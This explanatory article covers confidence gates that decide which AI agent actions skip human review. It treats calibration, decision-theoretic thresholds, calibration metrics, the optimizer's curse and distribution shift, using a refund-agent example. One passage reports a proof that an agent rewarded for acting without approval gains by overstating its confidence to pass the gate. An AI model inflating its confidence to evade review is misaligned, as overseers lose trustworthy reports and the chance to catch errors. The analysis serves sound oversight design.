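# When a calibrated confidence threshold can replace human review of an AI agent's decisions

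## What a confidence gate does

A confidence gate is a run-time rule that uses a confidence score to determine which of an AI system's decisions need human review. A decision takes effect immediately if its score reaches a set threshold; otherwise, a person must review it first. Developers use these gates mainly for AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model that call software tools to perform actions such as issuing payments, editing records and closing support tickets. An agent can work no faster than its reviewers if a person must approve every action, but without any review, all its mistakes take effect.

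*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), a review of how developers build such agents, describes the gate as one case of a wider pattern in which the agent runs alone until a warning sign, such as low confidence or an irreversible step, stops it and a human is brought in. Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Auto-advancing a decision means carrying it out with no human check beforehand. In finance this is called straight-through processing, and *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026), by a team at the Singapore bank OCBC, applies it to reading invoices and order forms.

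### One claim through the gate

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to decide 20,000 refund claims a month. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The agent reads the message, the order history and the refund policy, and proposes to pay. The software then gives the proposal a confidence score from 0 to 1, which the retailer reads as the probability that the decision is correct. The score is 0.996, above the threshold of 0.99, so the refund goes out without human review. Another customer says a parcel never came, although the courier recorded a delivery. The agent proposes to refuse the refund, and the proposal gets a score of 0.83, meaning an 83% probability that refusing is correct. Because the score is below the threshold, the gate sends the claim to a clerk, who decides.

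A review costs the retailer $4. A wrong decision, whether to pay a false claim or to refuse an honest one, costs $400 on average, including lost goods, lost customers and the fraud that results from easy payouts.

Suppose that 12,000 of the month's 20,000 decisions reach the threshold, and that 60 of those 12,000 are wrong. The gate's coverage, the share of all decisions that it auto-advances, is then 60%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the auto-advanced decisions, is 0.5%. A higher threshold usually lowers both, so the gate auto-advances fewer errors and the clerks have more decisions to review.

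A threshold of 0.99 implies a selective risk of at most 1% only if the score is calibrated. Calibration means that scores match outcomes, so about 90% of decisions with a score of 0.9 turn out correct. With a calibrated score, claims at exactly 0.99 are wrong about once in a hundred times and claims above it less often, so the error rate in the upper stream should stay below 1%. With an overconfident score, the same 12,000 claims might be right only 98% of the time, which would mean 240 errors instead of 60 with no change in how the gate runs.

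A calibrated score is also less informative about a single claim than it appears, because calibration is a property of groups of decisions, as Brom and Weigang (2026) stress in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. The coffee-machine refund decision is either right or wrong, and its calibrated score of 0.996 means that about 99.6% of decisions with similar scores are right.

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Suppose the agent is right on 95% of claims and the software gives every claim a score of 0.95. The score is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold passes either all the claims or none. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point to this extreme case in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct decisions from incorrect ones. A score's discrimination depends largely on where the score comes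 from.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token given the text before it. None of these is the probability that the finished decision is right, so developers have to construct a confidence score indirectly. They can average the token probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence, ask a second model to judge the decision, train a small classifier (a "probe") on the model's internal states, or run the model several times and count how often it reaches the same decision.

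Alves and Vermeersch, of the company Egen AI, compared all of these except repeated sampling. They had a small open model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading-comprehension questions whose answers were in a given passage. The model got 81% right. For each kind of score, they looked for a threshold at which the accepted answers would reach a target accuracy, then measured the remaining coverage.

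| Source of the score | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's internal states | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Separate classifier reading only the text (random forest) | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probabilities | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Typed decision model, untuned | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Second call to the model, as judge | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.0% | 0.0% |

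The probe performed best by a wide margin. It has only 2,305 trained parameters, which turn the model's internal activations at the end of an answer into a probability that the answer is correct. It also made the remaining human review more worthwhile, because at the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. But a probe needs thousands of graded answers to train on and access to the model's internals, which a retailer renting a commercial model does not have. And when Alves and Vermeersch tested it on six question sets it had not trained on, its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even after they chose a new threshold for those questions.

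Stated confidence did badly partly because the model used only 8 distinct values across all 10,705 answers, which left few places to set a threshold. The model, which was also the judge in the table, had two billion parameters, tiny by current standards, but stated confidence is also unreliable when stronger models assess long agent tasks. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), stronger models read the full record of an agent's run and stated the probability that the agent had succeeded. On each of three benchmarks, the best-calibrated version of this direct approach gave most runs a probability above 90%, while the agents had succeeded in 73%, 39% and 49% of runs.

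King and colleagues got better-calibrated numbers by splitting the claim "the task succeeded" into smaller claims, having a model score each one against the evidence in the record, and multiplying the scores. For a refund, the smaller claims might be that the photograph shows damage, that the request arrived before the deadline, and that the amount matches the order. If each scores 0.98, the product is 0.94, so the decision falls below a threshold of 0.99 even though each claim looked safe on its own. Multiplying the scores treats the claims as independent, which they often are not.

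Typed decision models are a newer kind of judge, available since 2026. The caller supplies a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option in a single pass ("pay 0.97, refuse 0.03") without writing any text. Laya, the open model in the table, was used as released, with no training on the task.

Agreement between repeated samples doesn't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. In the refund case, an agent that misreads the returns deadline will probably misread it five times out of five. Jin and colleagues found many such errors in document reading, where the model returned the same wrong value on every run. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), a study from Amazon, found that agents from one widely deployed model family repeated the identical tool call in 94–96% of resamples, which left almost no disagreement to measure.

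Zhao and colleagues also note that the leading commercial chat services hide their token probabilities. To work around this, they run a second model with open weights beside the agent, show it the same context and the proposed action, and read its probabilities. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, they asked the second model whether each solution was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. A correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one about 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the agent's own stated confidence and 50% for chance.

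They limit the claim to actions whose correctness someone could settle by reading the request and the action together. This limit matters in the refund example, because if the file contains no evidence about whether the missing parcel reached the doorstep, no amount of processing the file will produce a good score. Other evidence can help where it exists. Jin and colleagues combined the legibility of the scanned text, its position on the page, arithmetic checks and a second model's answer. At a target error rate of 10% or less, the share of fields their system could auto-approve rose from 0.1–7% to 49–72%.

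### Confidence, permission and calibration

Two other controls often go by similar names. The first is a permission classifier, a second model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of a person. GitHub (2026) sells one with Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers. When Copilot asks to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address, a language model evaluates the request, allows it if it is clearly safe, and otherwise asks the user.

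At the retailer, a permission classifier would block an attempt to export the customer database, however confident the agent was. But it would allow an ordinary refund based on a misread policy, because paying refunds is the agent's job. The confidence gate is meant to catch that kind of mistake. A system may well need both, and evidence that one works well doesn't show that the other does.

A calibration gate requires the score's measured calibration to meet a stated bar before anyone may switch on the confidence gate. The retailer might take several thousand past claims whose right answers it knows (a calibration set) and require that at least 99% of the decisions scored at or above 0.99 be correct. The past claims have to resemble the ones the confidence gate will handle. Brom and Weigang used English requests to set a threshold for Jev, a commercial typed decision model, so that the accepted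 decisions would be 95% accurate. The threshold kept that accuracy in 8 of 51 other language versions of the same task. A retailer that passed its test on English claims would therefore have to repeat it on Portuguese claims before using the confidence gate for them.

### A gate in use: GitHub's confidence levels

GitHub (2026) released a confidence gate as a public preview on July 23. It works on issues, the bug reports and requests that users file for a software project. An automation is an agent that runs without anyone starting it each time. It reads the issues and can label them, set their type and other fields, assign them to people or close them. For each change, the agent records a reason and rates its confidence high, medium or low.

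The threshold is a setting of the repository, the project's home on the site. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* lists four levels:

- Full control holds every change for review.
- Cautious, the default, applies only high-confidence changes.
- Balanced applies routine, clear-cut changes and holds anything ambiguous.
- Full automation applies everything except changes the agent has flagged as uncertain.

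Changes that miss the threshold wait as suggestions in a panel on the issue, where a person can accept or decline them one at a time or all at once, according to GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*. The person prompting the agent can also ask it to suggest a change, which then waits even if its rating is high. The gate applies only to these issue changes, not to automations that push code or open a request to merge it.

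GitHub calls the approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to edit issues can bypass the panel and make the change directly. Limits on what the agent can do have to be set through its permissions.

The ratings are words, and neither guide gives probabilities for them or a figure for how often high-confidence changes turn out to be right. A project therefore can't check calibration in the strict sense until it counts outcomes itself. This is probably tolerable for labels, because a maintainer who notices a wrong one can remove it with a click, and the recorded reason shows why it was applied.

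### Removing the person from the upper stream

The refund retailer has more at stake. Reviewing all 20,000 claims costs it $80,000 a month, and skipping review of the 12,000 high-scoring ones saves $48,000. The errors cost $24,000 if 60 of those 12,000 are wrong and $96,000 if 240 are. These figures assume that the clerks would have caught every error, which probably overstates their accuracy. The retailer may not notice how many errors it is making, because the scores look the same in both cases and customers who receive money by mistake have little reason to report it.

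*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run scientific computing jobs. The agents may read freely and edit files in the user's own workflow directories, but a person must still approve every job submission. The paper says that letting a class of actions run unattended would require evidence that the agent can perform them reliably without human correction. The developers are collecting records of failures and user feedback for that purpose.

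Before the retailer tells its clerks to stop reading claims that the agent decides with confidence above 0.99, it would need evidence of how often those decisions are wrong and how many of the errors the clerks now catch. It would also need reason to expect both figures to hold for future claims.

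## What decision theory says about the threshold

A decision should go ahead without review when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of a review. The coffee-machine refund scored 0.996, so it has a 0.4% chance of being wrong. Paying it without review costs 0.004 × $400 = $1.60 on average, compared with $4 for a clerk's time. Refusing the missing-parcel claim, which scored 0.83, without review would cost 0.17 × $400 = $68 on average, so a clerk should see it. The retailer set its threshold at 0.99 because the two costs are equal at that score.

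### Chow's rule

The same comparison appears in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, set out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. In the form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the system should reject an input when the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. A review costs the retailer 1% as much as a wrong decision, so c is 0.01 and the threshold is again 0.99.

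If the scores are true probabilities, Chow's rule rejects the fewest cases of any rule that uses the same information and has the same error rate. The retailer could also estimate the number of errors among auto-advanced claims without checking any outcomes, by adding up each claim's chance of being wrong. On this view, reviewing everything uses clerks' time on claims that are almost certainly right and leaves less for the doubtful ones.

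### When the reviewer misses errors

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on rejection, but a clerk who reviews a claim may still get it wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is correct, L the loss from a wrong decision, c the cost of a review and m the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Auto-advancing then costs (1 − p)L on average. Review costs c + m(1 − p)L, because the retailer pays the clerk and still bears the errors that the clerk misses. Auto-advancing is at least as cheap when

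(1 − p)L ≤ c + m(1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − c / ((1 − m)L).

The table gives the threshold for a $4 review. Its last column uses a measured catch rate, discussed later with the other evidence on human reviewers.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Reviewer catches all errors | Catches half | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| $400 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| $400,000 | 0.99999 | 0.99998 | 0.99993 |

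The threshold is lower when reviewers catch fewer errors, because review then saves less. If 60 of the 12,000 high-scoring claims are wrong, clerks who catch 13.6% of errors stop about 8 of them, saving roughly $3,300 at a cost of $48,000. If the score is overconfident and 240 are wrong, they stop about 33 and save roughly $13,000. So this review can cost more than it saves even when the score is badly overconfident.

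A claim at 0.93 still has an expected cost of about $28, whether or not such a clerk reviews it, so 0.93 should not be read as a safe score. The formula compares only these two options, and a third may cost less than either. A more careful review that cost $10 and caught 90% of errors would bring the expected cost down to $10 + 0.1 × $28 = $12.80.

Reviewers also sometimes change correct decisions to wrong ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule with a fixed error rate after review, which can include these mistakes. They matter most at high scores, where nearly every decision is already correct. If a clerk catches every error but wrongly overturns one correct decision in 200, the cost of a review rises by about $2, and the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.985.

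The miss rate also varies from claim to claim. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), it is best to pass a case to a second decision-maker when the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost. For the retailer, review has to raise the chance of a correct decision by at least 4/400, or one percentage point. The missing-parcel claim may not meet this condition, even though its score is only 0.83. A clerk who reads the same file and can't find out what happened on the doorstep may also be right 83% of the time, in which case the $4 review wouldn't improve accuracy. The retailer can't tell from the agent's score whether review would help, because that depends on what the clerk knows.

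### Calibration at the threshold

The analysis so far treats p as a true probability, but a real score is only an estimate of one. The gate only checks which side of the threshold the score is on, so an error in the score matters only when it puts a decision on the wrong side. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule, which works without exact probabilities as long as each estimate is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. For example, a claim that scores 0.50 when its true probability is 0.80 goes to a clerk either way, because both values are below the threshold.

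Scores can be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated at the threshold. Suppose 10,000 claims score 0.90 and are right 92% of the time, while another 10,000 score 0.99 and are right 97% of the time. The average score and the average accuracy are both 94.5%, yet every claim the gate auto-advances has an expected cost of $12, three times the price of a review.

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in a family of typed decision models. The four-billion-parameter model's first-pass answers were well calibrated overall, but too many of the most confident ones were wrong. An operator aiming for a 5% error rate could accept only 2% of that model's answers, compared with about half for two larger models.

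Setting a separate threshold for each class can partly compensate for errors in the probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain such errors, and proposed per-class thresholds instead. The retailer could set one threshold for "pay" and another for "refuse".

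Training can also push scores over the threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that is rewarded both for accurate confidence and for acting without approval. They prove that the agent gains by overstating its confidence whenever the reward for passing the threshold outweighs the penalty for the overstatement. Under the Brier score, a common accuracy measure, that penalty is the squared difference between the agent's reported confidence and its true probability of being right. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.99 loses only 0.09² = 0.0081, so even a small reward for acting without approval can outweigh the penalty. One of the remedies they identify is role separation, which for the retailer would mean taking the score from a model that gets no reward when a claim passes.

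### Unequal losses

The $400 in the example is an average. A wrong decision about a mug might cost $40 and one about a television $2,000, which would put the thresholds at 0.90 and 0.998 with a perfect reviewer. A single threshold of 0.99 therefore sends too many mug claims to the clerks and too few television claims. A television claim with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.995 skips review, with an expected loss of $10.

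A confidence score gives the chance of an error but not its size, so better calibration won't fix this. In Lonkar's examples from financial documents, misreading a letter in a narrative paragraph matters much less than turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes that the people responsible for a workflow assign each field a severity class before testing, based on how the field is used. A date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. Each critical kind of field then has to meet its own error limit, because high accuracy on many harmless fields can otherwise hide failures on payment amounts.

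Errors that score above the threshold may also cost more than the average error. A fraudster who has studied the refund policy will write claims that look correct, and some will score above 0.99. If errors above the threshold cost $1,200 each, the threshold should be about 0.997. The L in the formula has to be the loss from these errors, which an average over all past errors may understate.

### What the score is a probability of

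A score can be calibrated for the wrong event. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge, before answering, whether they could solve a question or should hand it to a stronger system. For open-ended mathematics, the researchers counted a question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, which they note differs from accuracy on a single attempt.

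A gate carries out only one attempt, and the chance that this attempt succeeds can be much lower than the chance that at least one of several does. If each of five independent attempts has a 40% chance of success, a perfectly calibrated score for "solvable", meaning that at least one succeeds, would be 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The attempt the gate carries out would still have a 60% chance of being wrong.

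In the refund case, the score has to be the probability that the whole decision is right, because the $400 loss depends on that. The probability that the photograph shows a crack isn't enough, since the customer may have dropped the machine, in which case the retailer owes no refund. A model's confidence that it has read each digit on a receipt correctly isn't enough either.

### Errors over many steps

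Refund claims are separate decisions, so their errors add up. Fifty claims auto-advanced at 0.99 confidence have an expected loss of 50 × 0.01 × $400 = $200, which the rule already includes. Errors compound when a job succeeds only if every step is right. If each of fifty steps independently succeeds with probability 0.99, the job succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

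Suppose the retailer's agent handles a product recall in fifty steps, and one wrong step spoils the job at a cost of $400. If each step has a 0.99 probability of being correct, a threshold of 0.99 on each step lets all fifty through. But if errors are independent, the whole job has an expected loss of about $158, and the same threshold applied to the job would send it to a clerk. For the job to reach 0.99, each step would need a probability of about 0.9998. The threshold should therefore apply to the unit of work that determines the loss, which here is the whole job.

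Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this relationship. If errors at each step are independent, raising accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the length of task the model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

Real agents depart from independence in both directions:

- *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) chained together tasks that the model GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the time when they stood alone. Independence predicts about 35% success over twenty of them, and the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result.
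- *Beyond pass@1* (2026), with 23,392 episodes across ten models, found several cases of the opposite. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long. It managed 22.2%.
- In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error.

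Multiplying the step scores gives the retailer a rough estimate of how often the agent will complete a whole recall correctly. The actual rate can be higher if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, and will be lower if it builds on them. To know the rate, the retailer would have to measure success on whole recalls.

### The optimizer's curse

Many agents produce several candidate answers and carry out the one with the highest score. Suppose the refund agent drafts four resolutions of a claim, each with a true probability of 0.96 of being right. Each draft independently scores either 0.99 or 0.93, with equal chances, so the scoring errors average out to zero.

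A single draft reaches the threshold half the time. The highest-scoring of four drafts reaches it unless all four fall below it, which happens one time in 16, so the gate passes 94% of claims. The winning score averages about 0.986, but the winning draft is right only 96% of the time. Each claim that passes has an expected loss of $16.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. With three equally good options and unbiased estimates, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better, because that option usually gets the highest estimate even without a favorable error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper puts the average overstatement at 0.54 standard deviations when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie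 three apart. The effect grows with the number of options. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives an average overstatement of 1.03 standard deviations for four equally good options and 1.77 for sixteen.

The scores in the four-draft example are unbiased but not calibrated, since drafts scoring 0.99 are right 96% of the time. A calibration test on single drafts would reveal this. Selection can also make a score overconfident even when it looks safe in such a test. Zhuang and colleagues used a nine-billion-parameter model to score candidate answers. Considered individually, answers it rated between 80% and 90% were right 92% of the time. Among winners chosen from 32 candidates, answers in the same range were right 78% of the time. The losing candidates' scores contain information about the problem's difficulty that the winner's score alone does not.

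Thresholds chosen on single answers failed for the same reason. When Zhuang and colleagues applied them to the best of 16 candidate answers, the error rate exceeded the 5% target in 44 of 67 pairings of an answering model with a scoring model. The error rate stayed within the target in all 67 pairings when they set the threshold using the selected answers. A retailer whose agent drafts four resolutions should therefore test the score on the selected drafts.

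### Irreversible actions

Some writers would require human approval for certain actions regardless of the confidence score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that stops the agent if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. Under this rule, the agent can't take an irreversible action on its own even with a score of 0.999999. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) would expand an agent's authority one class of action at a time but permanently keep a minimum set of approval requirements.

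*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". If the retailer can reopen a wrongly refused claim the next day, the error leads to an apology and a late payment. If the agent deletes the only copy of the payment records, the retailer can't limit the loss afterward.

The approval floor can also be framed as a cost comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats placing the human approval gate as an optimisation problem, whose solution depends on the ratio of harm to review cost and on how fast errors spread through later unreviewed actions. On this view, the floor is an ordinary threshold with a very large L. If a mistaken deletion costs $400,000, the threshold is 0.99999, and a decision that truly reached it could go ahead without review.

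The reply is mathematically correct, but in practice it often leads to the same result as the floor. Nobody can estimate L well for an event that has never happened. If the loss could be anywhere from $40,000 to $4 million, the threshold lies between 0.9999 and 0.999999, and most retailers cannot build a track record long enough to support even 0.99999. Review is also cheap when such actions are rare. Checking 100 deletions a month costs $400, so the retailer wastes at most $400 a month if the check is unnecessary. Expected cost also treats one loss of $4 million as no worse than 10,000 losses of $400, which is wrong for a company that the single loss would bankrupt.

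The cost comparison is a reason not to require human review of every irreversible action. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* includes sending emails and making purchases among its examples of such actions. A retailer can seldom recover a refund once it has paid, so a literal reading of the rule would send every refund to a clerk, even though the loss is modest and its size is known from thousands of past cases. The argument for mandatory review is much stronger where the worst loss is very large or unknown. Even there, the protection depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them would let through about six of every seven mistaken deletions.

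## Calibration tests on labelled data

The most direct test of a confidence score uses past decisions with known right answers. Suppose the retailer reruns the agent on 10,000 settled refund claims, half a month's volume, and records each score and whether the decision was correct. Real scores take many values, but four are enough to show how the standard measures work.

| Score | Claims | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
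|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 6,000 | 5,970 | 99.5% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,880 | 94% |
| 0.85 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 300 | 60% |

Altogether the agent decides 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly. This overall accuracy of 95% is the base rate.

### Scores against accuracy

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its score. If the scores are calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the retailer's diagram, the 0.995 point lies on the diagonal, the 0.95 point just below it, and the other two above it.

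The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |score − accuracy|

Here n is the number of decisions in a group and N is the total. The table gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0145.

When scores take many values, the tester has to sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and use the average score in each. The result depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. In the miscalibrated example from the discussion of thresholds above, claims scored at 0.90 were right 92% of the time, and an equal number scored at 0.99 were right 97% of the time. If one bin runs from 0.90 to 1.00, its average score and accuracy are both 94.5%, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, the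 ECE is 0.02.

ECE can also miss miscalibration above the confidence gate's threshold. Suppose 200 of 10,000 decisions score 0.995 but only 95% of them are correct, while all the others score below 0.99 and are perfectly calibrated. The 200 add only 0.02 × 0.045 = 0.0009 to the ECE, which almost any calibration gate would accept. Yet at a threshold of 0.99, they are the only decisions the confidence gate auto-advances, and 10 of them are wrong instead of the one expected from their scores. Each of the 200 has an expected cost of $20, five times the price of a review. A calibration gate for the retailer should therefore measure accuracy above the threshold separately.

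### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence score and y is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.995, a wrong decision adds about 0.99 to the sum being averaged, and a correct one adds almost nothing. The retailer's Brier score is 0.0407. Overstating or understating confidence always worsens the expected score, and calculating the score doesn't require grouping decisions into bins.

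A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the calibration error with the gaps squared, Σ (n/N) × (score − accuracy)². For the retailer it is 0.0009.
- Resolution is Σ (n/N) × (accuracy − base rate)², which grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. Here it is 0.0077, most of it from the 500 claims at 0.50.
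- Uncertainty is base rate × (1 − base rate), or 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. It depends only on how often the agent is right.

The constant score of 0.95 described earlier is useless for gating, but its ECE is zero, which is better than the agent's. However, its resolution is also zero, and its Brier score of 0.0475 is worse than the agent's 0.0407.

### Ranking and coverage

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The retailer's score has a ROC-AUC of 0.86, and the constant score has 0.5. Halving all of the retailer's scores would ruin their calibration but leave the ROC-AUC unchanged, because the scores would stay in the same order.

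The risk-coverage curve shows what each possible threshold would do:

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors auto-advanced | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 60% | 30 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 150 | 1.9% |
| 0.85 | 95% | 300 | 3.2% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% |

The area under this curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* why two systems should be compared at the same coverage. One model might answer 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, while a second answers 80% of them with 90% accuracy. The second could be just as good at recognising its errors, because it might also reach 99% accuracy on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

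A retailer with a fixed accuracy target can read its coverage off the curve. At a target of 99% it can auto-advance 60% of claims, and at 98% it can auto-advance 80%. Of all these measures, coverage at a target is the closest to the retailer's decision, but it can hide a high error rate among claims just above the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.995 to 0.95 adds 2,000 claims, of which 120 are wrong. That saves $8,000 in reviews and costs up to $48,000 in errors, yet the combined 8,000 claims still meet the 98% target because the 6,000 safer claims raise the average accuracy. The retailer therefore also needs to check the accuracy of the claims just above the threshold.

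### Eight scores on the same answers

Alves and Vermeersch tested eight kinds of score, including three classifiers that read only the text. Coverage figures for six of the eight appeared earlier. The table below adds calibration, discrimination and a stricter accuracy target for the same 10,705 answers.

| Source of the score | ECE | ECE after rescaling | ROC-AUC | Resolution | Coverage at 97% accuracy |
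|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal states | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 0.064 | 38.2% |
| Text classifier (XGBoost) | 0.27 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 4.2% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 4.6% |
| Text classifier (linear) | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.056 | 2.8% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.051 | 8.4% |
| Typed decision model (Laya) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.029 | 0.1% |
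| Second call as judge | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.029 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.57 | 0.012 | 0.0% |

Stated confidence tied for the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.07, but it could not be used to automate any answers, even at the 90% accuracy target. Its values clustered near the base rate, much like the constant score. The probe's ECE was three times as high, yet it could be used to automate 62.1% of answers at 95% accuracy.

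The probe's scores were too low. Alves and Vermeersch had trained it with weights that made correct answers count for less. Its training questions also had one reference answer each, while most of the validation questions had several, so the validation answers had more ways to be right. They corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to the labelled outcomes:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

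Here p is the old score and q the new one. Rescaling cut the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. It preserves the order of the scores when a is positive, so it changes neither the ROC-AUC nor the coverage available at a given accuracy. After rescaling, every method had an ECE of 0.02 or less, but coverage at 95% accuracy still ranged from zero to 62.1%.

Similar Brier scores can result from opposite faults. Before rescaling, the probe scored 0.16 and stated confidence scored 0.15, both about the same as a constant score. The probe had high resolution, but its large calibration error cancelled the benefit, while stated confidence had little calibration error and little resolution. Rescaling lowered the probe's score to 0.09 and left stated confidence at 0.15.

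ROC-AUC can also mislead, because it averages over the whole ranking while a strict gate uses only the top. The three text classifiers and the token probabilities all reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. Laya was well calibrated across the whole range and had a ROC-AUC of 0.74, but its coverage at 95% accuracy was only 0.2% because too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong.

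Alves and Vermeersch first chose and evaluated each threshold on the same answers, which can make a threshold look better than it is. They then split the answers into ten parts, choosing the threshold on nine and testing it on the tenth. The probe's coverage at 95% fell only from 62.1% to 61.9%. The linear text classifier did worse. With a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy, it was 94.2% accurate on the held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice what was intended.

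All the answers in the experiment came from one small model, compressed to run on less memory, and a larger model might judge its own answers much better. Only 164 questions came without a passage containing the answer, too few to rank the methods. On those questions the probe's advantage disappeared, with a ROC-AUC of 0.62 against 0.66 for the judge. The question sets are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs both researchers, paid for the study.

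### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it now handles. Alves and Vermeersch measured its effect with 8,724 questions from six other collections, including biomedical abstracts, school exams and film plots. The model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. With the probe's threshold left at 0.5, accuracy on the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

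The probe's ranking degraded less than its threshold. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and it remained the best of the eight scores on all six collections. But even with a newly chosen threshold, the probe reached only the 20.7% coverage at 95% accuracy mentioned earlier, and no other method exceeded 0.4%.

The model was wrong more often, and the probe was also worse at spotting its errors. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but the retailer's figures illustrate the effect of lower accuracy alone. At a threshold of 0.995, the gate passes 62.8% of correct decisions and 6% of wrong ones. Suppose a new returns policy cuts the agent's accuracy from 95% to 85%, while the gate keeps passing the same fraction of each. Of 10,000 claims, it would then auto-advance about 5,340 correct decisions and 90 wrong ones. Selective risk would rise from 0.5% to 1.7%, even though the score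 ranks claims as well as before.

The retailer therefore needs a fresh labelled sample after any change in the policy, the product range or the model. It also needs audits after launch to detect such changes.

### A gate inside an agent

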